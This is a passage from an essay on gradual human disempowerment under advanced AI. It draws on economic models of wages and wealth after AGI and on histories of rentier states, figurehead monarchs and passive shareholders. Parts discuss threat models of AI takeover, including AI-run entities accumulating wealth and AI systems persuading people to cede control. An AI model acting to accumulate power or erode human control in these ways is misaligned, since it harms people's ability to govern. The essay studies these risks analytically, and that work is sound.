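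AI can't explain most of this. The share has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010, so more than half of the fall since 2000 came long before people used chatbots at work. Barr said that the decline sped up after the pandemic and was particularly steep over the past year. Part of it comes from changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital. For the rest, he listed technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and weaker bargaining power. According to Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, the economy's surprising productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*).

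Work hasn't disappeared either. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, Americans outside farming worked 0.2% more hours and produced 2.6% more, but their hourly pay rose only 0.7% after inflation, so they received a smaller share of what they produced. Steady total hours can also hide losses in particular groups. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, used payroll records to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% relative to that of other workers. These changes are roughly what we would expect in the early years of displacement, but several more ordinary explanations would also predict them.

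### When machines can do everything

Economists have tried to work out what would happen to wages under artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can do. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to perform them. As computing improves, machines can do a growing fraction of the tasks, Φ, and only people can do the rest. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one kind limits the value of all the others. With the numbers that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, total output is

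Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers and A is the general level of technology. They start with A = 0.5, K = 4.6, L = 1 and Φ = 0.608, which gives workers about two-thirds of all income. If the stock of machines stays the same but the machines learn to do more, the formula gives these results:

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
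|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 2.14 | 1.40 | 66% |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 46% |
| 82% or more | 2.80 | 0.50 | 18% |

Output rises by almost a third and the wage falls by almost two-thirds. The wage reaches its lowest point while people are still needed for 18% of tasks. By then there are more people than the tasks only people can do require, so some have to take tasks a machine could do, at a wage equal to the cost of using the machine. Competition with those workers lowers everyone else's pay to the same level.

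In practice, owners would respond by building more machines, which would make human workers scarce again and raise their pay. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year indefinitely, and wages grow almost as fast. If AI learns to do everything within 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In both cases the economy then grows by 18% a year while the wage stays at 0.50, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly learns a great many tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year.

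When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even in the slow scenario, and labour is no longer scarce after 25. But wages would keep growing if a society reserved enough "nostalgic jobs" for people, such as those of priests and judges, even after machines could do them.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful about pay but equally bleak about the labour share. He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do any kind of work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power will grow without limit. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from work the economy could keep growing without. His examples of bottlenecks include energy, food, decision making, policing and national security. Live performances, hospitality and the work of judges may not be bottlenecks.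 In his model, AI ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too.

People would still earn something, because their work would save computing power, which costs money. But no employer would pay a worker more than the cost of the computing that could replace her. Since wages would be capped while the economy could keep growing, labour's share of income would fall towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the economy's computers could one day perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would then supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total computing power.

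Restrepo also proves that total wages would never fall below their level before AGI. If some workers cut themselves off from the rest of the economy and carried on as before, they would produce as much as they used to. If that were more than they could earn by staying in it, a competitive economy would already have organized their work that way, so the wages they could earn by staying must be at least as high.

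This result is more compatible with the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model than it seems. Restrepo's economy before AGI uses human skill but no machines. In Korinek and Suh's economy, a worker with no machines would produce 0.50, which is also the wage after the collapse. The rest of her original 1.40 came from having 4.6 machines to work with. To work the old way again, she would have to compete for those machines with businesses that no longer need anyone to operate them, and the rent would have risen from 0.16 to 0.50. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if the economy depends on other scarce resources. For example, a farm without AI still needs land, and the owners of data centres may be willing to pay more for it.

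For that reason, his guarantee is not much comfort to someone who lives on today's wages. He suggests a universal income paid for by the owners of computing power, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns.

### Would people pay for other people?

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider what this would mean for inequality. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that the rich pull ever further ahead because they save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulated more capital, the return on it fell and wages rose. Once robots can hold the hammers, nothing corrects the growing gap. Even if everybody then saved at the same rate, earned the same return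 and paid the same tax, Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95, on a scale from 0 (all incomes are equal) to 1 (one person gets everything). The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, takes issue with the claim that labour's share will go to zero, and Trammell himself later returned to it in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). People may want some things precisely because a person makes them. A robot could play the violin perfectly and part of the audience would still rather hear a violinist. Trammell describes a consumer whose satisfaction is

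u = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

where K now stands for machine-made goods and L for human-made ones. She doesn't care much about the human touch. Machine-made goods can give her up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-made ones only 1. But machines multiply and people don't, and each extra machine-made good is worth less to her than the one before. If L stays at 1 and prices reflect what one more unit is worth to her, she spends 9% of her budget on human-made goods when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Everyone could end up making a living from concerts and football.

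Trammell doesn't expect this to happen. Other things will stay scarce too, including minerals, beaches and machines' newest inventions. People may also keep spending on things like weapons and lawsuits, however much they already have, because they are competing with one another. Human-made goods also take time to use. Someone who prefers a driverless taxi won't take one with a driver even if the ride is free, and people with excellent machine-made entertainment may not sit through a play. In the United States, wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6% of national output. That share could grow many times and still be too small to support most of the population, particularly if the money went to a few stars.

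### How owners could lose ground without being robbed

If wages shrink to almost nothing, influence in the economy depends on who owns the capital. Davidson expects capital income to keep people in control, and no one's property is taken away in these models. But an owner's share of the capital can still shrink if others save more than he does.

Suppose that all wealth earns 20% a year. People own 95% of it and spend an amount equal to 5% of their wealth each year, so what they own grows by 15%. Entities run by AI own the other 5%, spend nothing and grow by the full 20%. People start with 19 times as much as the entities, and after *t* years they have

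19 × (1.15/1.20)ᵗ

times as much. Their share of all wealth drops to 69% after 50 years and 21% after 100, and they lose their majority after about 69 years. Nobody has robbed them. After 50 years they are more than a thousand times richer than when they began, and they can spend a thousand times more. But they would be outbid for anything that can't be multiplied, such as land or a controlling stake in a company. The 20% matters less than one might think, because the gap between the two growth rates does most of the work. At a return of 10%, people would have 65% after 50 years.

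Changing the other assumptions has a larger effect.

| Change to the example | People's share after 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| People spend 1% of their wealth instead of 5% | 93% | 89% |
| People earn 18% while AI-run entities earn 20% | 48% | 4% |
| AI-run entities start with 0.1% instead of 5% | 99% | 93% |
| Yearly tax of 5% on the wealth of AI-run entities | 95% | 95% |
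| The same tax on everyone's wealth | 67% | 18% |

A 5% tax on the wealth of the AI-run entities, which takes a quarter of their income, stops the drift if the government spends the proceeds. The same tax on everyone makes the drift slightly worse, unless the government, instead of spending the money, gives it to people and they save it. Trammell and Patel also suggest a minimum rate of spending, which would work like a tax on whoever saves the most.

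The disputed premise is that some wealth has no human owner who spends it. Legally, an AI owns nothing today. A company belongs to its shareholders, and if it reinvests every penny for a century, they or their heirs own the result. On that view people always hold 100% of the wealth, and the example describes families who save more growing richer than families who save less. Trammell and Patel make the argument mainly in this form. They expect wealth to end up with those who start out rich, save nearly everything and bind their heirs to do the same.

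Their essay also points to wealth for which the premise is closer to true. Family trusts can stop heirs from spending the money quickly, and charitable foundations have no owners in the ordinary sense. American foundations must pay out 5% of their assets a year, but there are ways around the rule, and a foundation earning several times that would keep growing anyway. People run these bodies today. If they left the investing to AI and the rules forbade anyone to draw the money down, some wealth would resemble that in the example, even if no legislature had let a machine own property. No one knows whether such wealth would ever reach 5% of the total, and the table shows how much depends on that.

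People would also have decades to notice and pass a tax, but collecting it could be harder. Trammell and Patel point out that investors can escape a tax by putting all their new money into another country, and that faster growth makes this quicker. An investor with equal holdings in two countries needs around a decade to have twice as much in the low-tax one at a 5% return, but little more than two years at 20%. The country that attracts the capital might soon be too powerful for the others to punish.

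Korinek and Lockwood (2026) treat taxing autonomous AGI systems as a harvesting problem. As with a forest, taking less now leaves more to take later, so the best tax rate depends on how patient people are. But a government that waits has to be sure that it will still be able to collect. In the example, a government that waited a century would be trying to tax the owners of 79% of everything.

### Governments that live on oil

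Nearly all these remedies depend on a government continuing to care about people whose work and taxes it no longer needs. The closest thing to evidence about this comes from oil states. In *The Rentier State* (1987), Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani described a *rentier state* as one that lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and needs little tax from its citizens. A few people produce the income and the government distributes it. In Luciani's account, a citizen who is unhappy with his share has more reason to seek a larger one for himself than to join others in demanding a say. The government can buy support with jobs and subsidies, and it doesn't have to ask citizens to consent to a tax.

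Michael Ross tested the idea in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and whether they were in the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations: oil governments taxed little and spent freely, they could afford more repression, and their citizens did not move into the industrial and service jobs in which people elsewhere had learned to organise.

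Comparing countries with each other can mislead us about how oil affects democracy. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and many oil dictatorships were already dictatorships before they found it. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore compared countries with their own past, using data from as far back as 1800. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely on oil and minerals.

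Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that looking at the whole period hides a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies controlled most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry and collected the money themselves. When they reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that oil did hold back democracy after that change. I find the reply persuasive, though choosing where to split the data after seeing the results always carries some risk of a false result.

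Ross's later work suggests that oil mostly helps existing autocracies survive. There is much less evidence that it brings down rich, established democracies.

### Norway, the Gulf and Alaska

Norway had a parliamentary government by 1884 and votes for all adults by 1913, decades before drillers found its first large oil field in 1969. When the oil money came, voters and a free press could watch where it went. The state put the money into a fund that invests abroad, which Norwegians own together through a government they can vote out. A budget rule limits spending over time to the fund's expected real return, currently set at 3% a year, which is close to the thrifty row of the table.

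The Gulf's ruling families were already in power when oil income arrived. They gave citizens public-sector jobs, cheap energy and free health care, and took little or no income tax. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of new spending, and his government banned demonstrations. Kuwait has had an elected parliament for most of the time since 1963, with the power to question ministers and block laws. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, but Kuwaitis kept their benefits. The foreign labourers who build the Gulf's cities have little money and no say in government. Gulf citizens also have little say, but they are well off by the standards of most of the world, which makes theirs a case of relative disempowerment.

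Norway is good evidence that a democracy with good institutions can survive an oil windfall, but only weak evidence about what would happen to one if machines did all the work. Norwegians still work and pay some of the highest taxes in the world, so their government still needs them.

Alaska comes closer to income without work, though on a small scale. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000, from a fund built on oil revenue. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found that the dividend had no effect on total employment, although more people worked part-time. Nobody can live on that amount, so the finding is weak evidence of how people would behave if they could.

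In 2016, with oil prices low, Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half the money for the dividend, cutting each payment to $1,022. A state senator sued, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend had to compete for money in the budget every year like any other programme. Residents had thought of the dividend as their share of the oil. They had nominal authority over the fund as its beneficiaries, but the governor and the legislature controlled the payment in practice. Residents could still vote against both at the next election, and most of them had wages in the meantime.

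### The intelligence curse

An oil state gains less from schools, roads and hospitals than a government funded by workers' taxes, and its people often live worse than the country's income would suggest. Drago and Laine (2025) apply this theory to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that governments and companies that get their revenue from AI will be in the same position, with much more at stake. In the introduction, they warn that automating all work would "remove the need for regular people" in the economy.

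The analogy understates the risk in one respect, because oil states still need a lot of people. The Saudi package of 2011 included 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry, because the king needed police. When protests threatened Bahrain's monarchy that year, Saudi troops and Emirati police came to help it. Foreign workers run much of the Gulf's economy and could halt it by leaving. In Iran in 1978, striking oil workers cut production from nearly six million barrels a day to well under two million, which helped to bring down the shah. If machines had run the wells, no oil workers could have gone on strike. A state with automated oil fields, offices and police would depend on its citizens far less than any oil monarchy has.

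In other respects the analogy may be too pessimistic. Oil money in a rentier state goes straight to the government, and Andersen and Ross's reply to Haber and Menaldo suggests that this is when it harms democracy. AI profits go first to companies, so the government would have to tax them, which gives them a reason to demand a say in return. Unfortunately, the companies with that say would be a handful of very large firms. Most of the countries now leading in AI are also already democracies, unlike the Gulf states in the 1970s, though China is an obvious exception.

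Trammell and Patel doubt that democracy needs useful workers. They write that power may come from being "sufficient for destruction" as well as from being necessary for production, and that AI could spread the ability to do harm widely. They suggest that a society, with some imagination, might leave ordinary people enough of that power to make rulers listen, and they compare this to going to the gym once work no longer keeps people fit. The idea is ingenious, but a government would have excellent reasons to take such power away, and most of its citizens would want it to, because they would not feel safer knowing that their neighbours could make a virus.

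Drago and Laine propose to prevent AI catastrophes without centralising control, spread AI that makes people more useful, and "democratize institutions" as AI grows more powerful. Keeping people useful gets harder with every task that machines learn, and in Restrepo's model it eventually fails for all the work that growth depends on. Stronger institutions seem more promising, and Norway's history suggests building them before the money arrives. Workers who can still strike, and whose taxes the government still needs, have much more power to demand a public share of the capital than pensioners who ask for it later.

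## Kings who kept the crown and lost the power

Most surviving royal families have kept their titles but lost their power. The Gulf's ruling families kept both because the oil money came to them. *The Functions of Constitutional Monarchy*, by Ginsburg, Rodriguez and Weingast, counts 42 countries with a monarch. Eight of those monarchs, mostly in oil-rich states, are absolute rulers, and in the other 34 somebody else heads the government. Kings are therefore a common example in arguments about whether people could keep nominal authority over a world that AI runs. The histories of the Franks, Britain and Japan differ greatly, in ways that matter for the analogy.

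### The Franks and their mayors

The Merovingian family ruled the Franks, in what is now France and some of its neighbours, from the late fifth century. By the 740s, an official called the mayor of the palace ran the kingdom. According to Einhard's *The Life of Charlemagne*, the king had little left except long hair, a beard and a throne. He received ambassadors and gave them answers that others had dictated. He owned one modest estate, lived on an allowance and travelled in an ox-cart.

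Einhard had a motive for describing the kings this way. The last mayor, Pepin, took the crown from them, and Pepin's son Charlemagne brought Einhard up. Einhard writes in his preface that it would be ungrateful not to record Charlemagne's deeds. McKitterick (2000), in *The Illusion of Royal Power in the Carolingian Annals*, points out that Einhard wrote seventy years after the event and says that historians have wrongly treated him as a reliable witness. She quotes François Hotman, a sixteenth-century lawyer, who suspected that Pepin's family had found clever men to exaggerate the laziness of the old kings. The ox-cart may therefore be a caricature, but nobody doubts that the mayors governed.

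The mayor had started as the head of the king's household. He controlled access to the king and influenced which land and offices the king gave out, which mattered most when the king was a child, as several were after 639. Noble families fought each other for the post. In 687 Pepin's grandfather, a mayor from the eastern part of the kingdom, beat the western army and its king but left him on the throne. When the grandfather died, his widow claimed to govern on behalf of a six-year-old grandson. The western nobles rebelled and routed the boy's army in 715, and King Dagobert III then appointed one of the victors as mayor, as the open textbook chapter *The Succession* recounts. These wars decided which nobles would govern in the name of a king who had little power himself.

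One mayor had already tried to take the throne for his family. When King Sigibert III died in the 650s, his mayor, Grimoald, cut off the hair of Sigibert's small son, sent the boy to Ireland and made his own son king. Grimoald and his son were both killed for this, according to *The Cambridge Medieval History*. The exiled boy came back about twenty years later and reigned. An Oxford thesis, *A Critical Study of the Liber Historiae Francorum*, suggests why the attempt failed. It examines a chronicle from 727 and finds that the leading western nobles, though divided into factions, could unite around loyalty to the legitimate king. A mayor who replaced a Merovingian king, instead of governing for him, gave all his rivals the same cause.

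Charles Martel, Pepin's father, was more careful. When the king died in 737, Charles left the throne empty and kept governing. But his sons faced revolts as soon as he died, and in 743 they made another Merovingian, Childeric III, king. The old history *Pippin King of the Franks* guesses that they wanted a better claim to the obedience of Aquitaine and Bavaria. If so, even a king with no land or soldiers could strengthen the claim of the two most powerful men in the kingdom.

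The Medieval Sourcebook's *Annals of Lorsch* records that in 749 Pepin sent two churchmen to ask Pope Zachary about kings who had the title but no real authority. The pope answered that whoever had the power should have the title too. Pepin replaced Childeric as king, and Childeric went to a monastery with his head shaved. Einhard credits a different pope, Stephen, who took office only in 752. Pepin appears in legal documents as mayor in June 751 and as king by March 752, and Costambeys, Innes and MacLean say that almost everything else about the event is uncertain. McKitterick doubts that the pope was involved in 751 at all. If she is right, Pepin's supporters made up the approval later, presumably because they thought generations of governing the country did not by themselves entitle his family to the crown.

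### Britain

English kings lost their power in two stages, and the first was violent. According to *Limitations to Monarchical Power* (Blockmans, 2004), England probably had western Europe's worst record of attacks on kings and the people around them until the seventeenth century. Parliament's army defeated Charles I in a civil war, and Parliament's supporters beheaded him in 1649. The monarchy returned in 1660, but in 1688 James II fled from an invading Dutch army led by his son-in-law William, and Parliament gave the throne to William and his wife Mary. It also barred Catholics from the succession, and in 1701 it passed over the nearer Catholic heirs and chose Sophia of Hanover, a German princess whose descendants still reign (Institute for Government, *Future challenges for the monarchy*, 2023). Parliament had also learned to vote money for short periods, so kings had to keep summoning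 it.

After that, the changes were mostly peaceful. In March 1708 Queen Anne, on her ministers' advice, refused to approve a bill to arm a Scottish militia. No monarch has refused a bill since. In 1834 William IV became the last monarch to dismiss a prime minister, when he replaced Lord Melbourne with Sir Robert Peel. Peel could not win a majority in the election that followed, and Melbourne was back in office within five months.

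Queen Elizabeth II still had some choice over who became prime minister in 1963, when Harold Macmillan resigned between elections. Two years later the Conservatives began electing their leader, which removed that choice. Hazell and Morris conclude in *If the Queen Has No Reserve Powers Left* that by 2017 she had no real discretion over appointing a prime minister, approving bills or dissolving Parliament. Parliament abolished the royal power of dissolution in 2011 and restored it in 2022, but the prime minister still decides when to ask for an election.

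In *The English Constitution* (1867), the journalist Walter Bagehot divided the constitution into "dignified" parts, which win people's loyalty, and "efficient" parts, which govern. The monarchy was the main dignified part and the cabinet the main efficient one. This is close to the distinction between nominal authority and effective control, except that Bagehot thought the monarchy helped the cabinet govern by making people willing to obey. But in *The Crowned Republic?*, Craig finds that Victorians disagreed widely about how far the monarch's powers went, and that Bagehot's ideas about ceremony reveal little about what the monarchy meant to ordinary people.

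The king's title is still useful, mostly to people other than the king. Prosecutors bring cases in the King's name (UK in Changing Europe, *The British Monarchy*, 2023), and the legal commentator Green (2022) calls the Crown the theoretical basis of most public power in the country. Ministers can make treaties and send troops abroad under powers that once belonged to the king personally. Ministers took over these powers when kings stopped using them, and a prime minister can still do some things without a vote in Parliament because a medieval king could.

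Written constitutions can hide the change completely. Hazell and Morris, who compared eight European monarchies in *How has Monarchy survived in the era of Modern Democracy?*, write that a stranger reading Denmark's constitution would think the monarch ran the country. Only Sweden's constitution matches what happens in practice. Elsewhere, custom requires the monarch to follow the government's advice, and often a minister must sign as well. Monarchs approve hundreds of documents a week this way. Cigna's doctors did the same, but a patient who received a denial letter had reason to think a doctor had considered his case. Hardly anyone believes the King weighs up a bill before approving it, so his signature doesn't mislead people about whom to blame.

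Monarchs keep some influence. Bagehot said they have the right to be consulted, to encourage and to warn, and Hazell and Morris credit Queen Juliana of the Netherlands with preventing the execution of war criminals. But monarchs who try to use their formal powers tend to lose them. Christian X of Denmark dismissed his government in 1920 because he wanted to take back more territory from Germany than his ministers did. The unions called a general strike, and he gave way. The Grand Duke of Luxembourg said in 2008 that he could not approve a law allowing euthanasia, and parliament removed the need for his approval.

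### Japan

Japanese emperors reigned without ruling for most of a thousand years. From the ninth century, the Fujiwara family married its daughters to emperors and governed as regents for the sons of these marriages, with little need for soldiers. Warriors took over after a civil war in the 1180s. The emperor gave their leader the title of shogun, or military commander, and for most of the next seven centuries a shogun or someone acting for him governed the country. In 1221 a retired emperor, Go-Toba, raised an army to take power back. He lost within weeks, and the victors exiled him to a remote island for the rest of his life.

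No shogun ever took the throne for himself, as Pepin did. A shogun got his title from the emperor, so abolishing the emperor would have undermined his own claim to rule. The arrangement was convenient for centuries, but it left in place a higher authority that a shogun's enemies could appeal to.

American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s. In 1858 the shogun's government asked the emperor to approve an unpopular trade treaty, because it wanted the great lords to share responsibility for the agreement. He refused. The government signed anyway, which let its opponents accuse it of disobeying the emperor. In January 1868 samurai from the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū, acting in the name of a fifteen-year-old emperor, seized the palace gates in Kyoto and announced that imperial rule had returned. They then defeated the shogun's forces in a civil war.

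In the Meiji Restoration of 1868, the Japanese emperor's title helped to remove the people who governed, but their power went to the samurai who had spoken for him. The Restoration is therefore weak evidence that a ruler with only a title can regain power, though it is sometimes cited as proof. The constitution of 1889 let the emperor choose the ministers, but Ginsburg and colleagues write that he had little influence in practice and stayed out of the struggles between politicians and the army in the 1920s and 1930s. This slightly understates his influence. In August 1945 Japan's leaders were evenly divided over surrender, and the prime minister asked Emperor Hirohito to decide. He was able to choose surrender because his ministers could not agree and were prepared to obey him, two conditions that had seldom occurred together before.

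### Why powerless monarchies last

Ginsburg and colleagues argue that politicians keep powerless monarchs, rather than abolishing them, as a kind of insurance. Normally, the party that loses an election waits for the next one. But in a crisis, each party may fear that the other will seize power for good, and they may fight even though both would prefer a settlement. A monarch who belongs to neither side can sometimes arrange that settlement.

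Suppose a party would win a fight with probability *p*, the winner takes everything, which is worth 1, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by *c*. In a crisis without a monarch, the party can expect *p* − *c*. A monarch finds a settlement with probability *q*. If the settlement gives each party a share equal to its chance of winning, the party gets *p* when he succeeds and *p* − *c* when he fails, so he is worth *qc* to it in a crisis. If a crisis comes once in fifty years and he settles half of them, he is worth keeping as long as his upkeep costs each party less than *c*/100 a year, a limit that could be far above the expense of palaces if the fight would be a civil war.

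The best example is Spain, where soldiers took the parliament hostage in 1981 and claimed to be acting for King Juan Carlos. He telephoned the important generals, appeared on television in uniform and ordered the army back to barracks, and the coup collapsed. Ginsburg and colleagues also think that a monarch makes defeat more bearable for conservatives, who can see that the winners have spared something they value. They argue that keeping the emperor helped conservatives in occupied Japan to accept land reform.

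The theory is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. Constantine II of Greece forced out his elected prime minister in 1965 after a quarrel, and the crisis led to a military coup and later to the end of the monarchy. Malaysia's king appointed a prime minister during a political crisis in 2020 and did not allow a confidence vote when parliament met, which may have set democracy back. For Britain, Ginsburg and colleagues rely partly on the television series *The Crown* for its account of an alleged 1968 plot against Harold Wilson's government. They do include countries that lost their kings, and they describe their case histories as a check on the theory's plausibility rather than a test of it.

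A simpler explanation for why so many rich democracies have monarchs is that countries that avoided defeat and revolution kept them. Those countries would probably have been stable and prosperous without a monarch. Hazell and Morris note that most of Europe's other monarchies disappeared at the end of one of the world wars.

### Are kings a good analogy?

Kulveit used kings as an example in his reply to Davidson, who doubted that the people in charge of states and companies would let themselves lose power. Britain's tax authority, still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from officials who collected customs duties in the thirteenth century. The king then had a large say in setting the duties and could spend the money, but he now has almost none of that power. Duvenaud made the same comparison when speaking to Wiblin, asking how kings who once owned everything became figureheads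 with little freedom to act. He said it would be frightening to be the "useless head of state" of a machine economy that one did not understand.

A critic in the same online discussion as Kulveit replied that kings lost power through conflict rather than quiet delegation. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II defied it and was deposed. Britain lost its American colonies over George III's taxes, and the French executed Louis XVI. British politicians asked for the Crown's remaining power only after these events, and the kings prudently agreed. On this reading, the right analogy is AI systems violently taking over a few countries and the rest surrendering, which is much closer to the familiar story of an AI takeover.

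Another commenter objected that medieval kings claimed complete power but depended on their lords, who put up with a king largely because his court settled their disputes. This is a fair correction to Duvenaud's remark. English barons forced King John to accept Magna Carta in 1215, so kings never had much of the power they are supposed to have lost.

Ginsburg and colleagues' bargaining model helps with the disagreement about violence. Here *p* is now the king's chance of winning a fight with his opponents, and each side again loses *c* by fighting. The king will accept any share of power above *p* − *c*, and his opponents will let him keep any share below *p* + *c*. If *c* is 0.1 and both sides think his chance has fallen to 0.3, he can keep between 0.2 and 0.4 without a war. But if he still thinks it is 0.6, he will insist on at least 0.5, and they will fight. So the same decline can be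 peaceful or bloody, depending on whether the king's estimate of his chance exceeds his opponents' estimate by more than 2*c*.

Charles I overestimated his chances of defeating Parliament. His successors knew what had happened to him and, as the critic says, gave up more power without a fight. A peaceful concession is therefore weak evidence that a king faced no threat.

But threats don't explain everything. William IV used his legal right to dismiss Melbourne in 1834, and no army stopped him. He failed because his new minister could not get a majority in the Commons, and without one no government could pass laws or raise taxes for long. The reform riots of 1831 were a recent memory, but the immediate obstacle was that the state no longer worked without his opponents' cooperation. Kulveit has this kind of loss in mind. The Frankish case also supports Kulveit more than the critic allows. The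 nobles fought one another constantly, but over the right to act for a king who had already lost control of his own household.

The closest match to quiet delegation comes from China. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that emperors kept the final decision while the people who handled their documents gained the power to govern. After a great rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors needed to get orders to their generals faster than the civil service could, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs began to choose which reports the emperor saw first, and so which problems he treated as urgent. Niu compares the eunuchs with AI systems that rank documents, summarise evidence and draft decisions. Each step made the emperor's work easier, as delegation does for the principal in Aghion and Tirole's model.

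Even in China, however, delegation was only part of the cause, because the eunuchs also came to command the palace army. Niu's earlier example is Zhao Gao, a chancellor who brought a deer to court in 207 BC and called it a horse. Some officials agreed with him, and he had those who said it was a deer prosecuted. After that, nobody at court would tell the emperor anything that Zhao Gao didn't want him to hear.

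The histories suggest that rulers often lost power by delegating it, and that force, or the memory of it, usually kept them from taking it back. The events of 1834 are the best exception. Kulveit's argument needs more cases like it, because he expects competition and dependence to keep people out of power without anyone having to threaten them.

The critic also suggested that some kings lost power more gently, through the books they read. Most of the best writers were commoners, and many of them argued for limits on royal power and persuaded some kings and aristocrats. Voltaire was so much funnier than his royalist opponents that even the French court read him. AI systems could similarly persuade people to give up control. But the critic thought that people would be better placed than Louis XVI, because good writing would no longer be scarce. If AI could write brilliantly for either side,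 even a small group could pay for arguments for human control that were as entertaining as those against it. This would help only if people still chose what they read.

All of these rulers lost power to other people. Frankish nobles, British politicians and Japanese samurai gained it, and in Britain much of it eventually reached the voters, who have little reason to regret the change. Childeric lived on whatever the mayor chose to give him until the mayor no longer needed him. Modern monarchs live in great comfort, though Hazell and Morris call it a "gilded cage" because many cannot speak freely, choose a career or marry whom they like. Their comfort depends on voters being willing to pay for it. The people who replaced the old rulers still needed warriors, majorities or taxpayers, but a government run by machines might not need any of them.

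## Shareholders who own companies and do not run them

American shareholders lost control of large companies without anyone threatening them, so they fit the process Kulveit describes better than most kings do. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest American companies outside finance. Managers controlled 44% of these companies, which held 58% of the group's wealth, because no owner or small group of owners had enough shares to dominate. Only 11% had an owner with more than half the shares. The largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad owned about a third of 1% of its shares.

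These shareholders still had the right to elect the board. But the managers chose the candidates and sent shareholders forms, called proxies, to authorise someone else to vote for them, usually a committee the managers had picked. Shareholders who didn't sign could either travel to the meeting, where they would be outvoted, or not vote.

Berle and Means's description never fitted every company. Clifford Holderness found in *The Myth of Diffuse Ownership in the United States* (2009) that 96% of the listed companies in his sample had a shareholder who owned at least 5% of the shares. In most other countries, a family or the state often controls even the largest firms. But Berle and Means were right that shareholders rarely direct a company when its ownership is scattered.

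### Why no single owner checks

Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and a careful study of its directors would lead to changes worth $5 million. An investor with $10,000 of shares owns a millionth of the company, so she would gain $5. She would pay for the whole study, the other owners would get nearly all the benefit, and her vote would almost certainly not change the result. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal checks less as the stakes fall, and when a million owners share a company, each has almost nothing to gain from checking.

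Investment funds pool the shares of many savers, but the manager of an index fund, which buys shares in every company in a market index, would still have little reason to pay for the study. The fund might own 9% of the same company. Its savers would gain $450,000 from the study, but a manager who charges them 0.03% a year would earn only $135 a year more. Rival index funds own the same shares and would gain just as much without funding the research, so the manager wouldn't attract customers by paying for it.

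The number of votes makes this worse. Vanguard, one of the largest fund managers, voted on nearly 169,000 items in 2018. Many managers therefore pay a *proxy adviser*, a firm that studies company meetings and recommends how investors should vote. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, have more than 90% of the American market, according to *Proxy Advisors* (2026). ISS has over 3,000 clients and Glass Lewis about 1,300.

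A worker whose retirement savings are invested in shares can thus be several steps removed from the vote. She owns part of a fund, the fund owns the shares, its manager has the right to vote them, and an adviser recommends how to vote. The advisers' online platforms can even fill in the ballot beforehand, and those votes are cast unless the manager changes them.

### Funds that vote automatically

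Critics call this last habit "robo-voting". John Matsusaka and Chong Shu measured it in *Should We Worry About Robo-Voting?*, using more than 65 million votes that 14,582 mutual funds cast between 2008 and 2021. Funds don't usually disclose which adviser they use, so Matsusaka and Shu inferred it from the format of the funds' official voting reports. They counted a fund family (all the funds under one manager) as a robo-voter if at least 99% of its votes in a year matched the recommendations it followed.

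By that definition, 33% of fund families were robo-voters in 2021. About 22% followed ISS, 4% followed Glass Lewis and 6% followed the company's own management. With a stricter cut-off of 99.9%, the total was 20%. But most of these families were small. They cast only about 2% of votes in recent years, and their combined vote exceeded the winning margin in fewer than 2% of elections.

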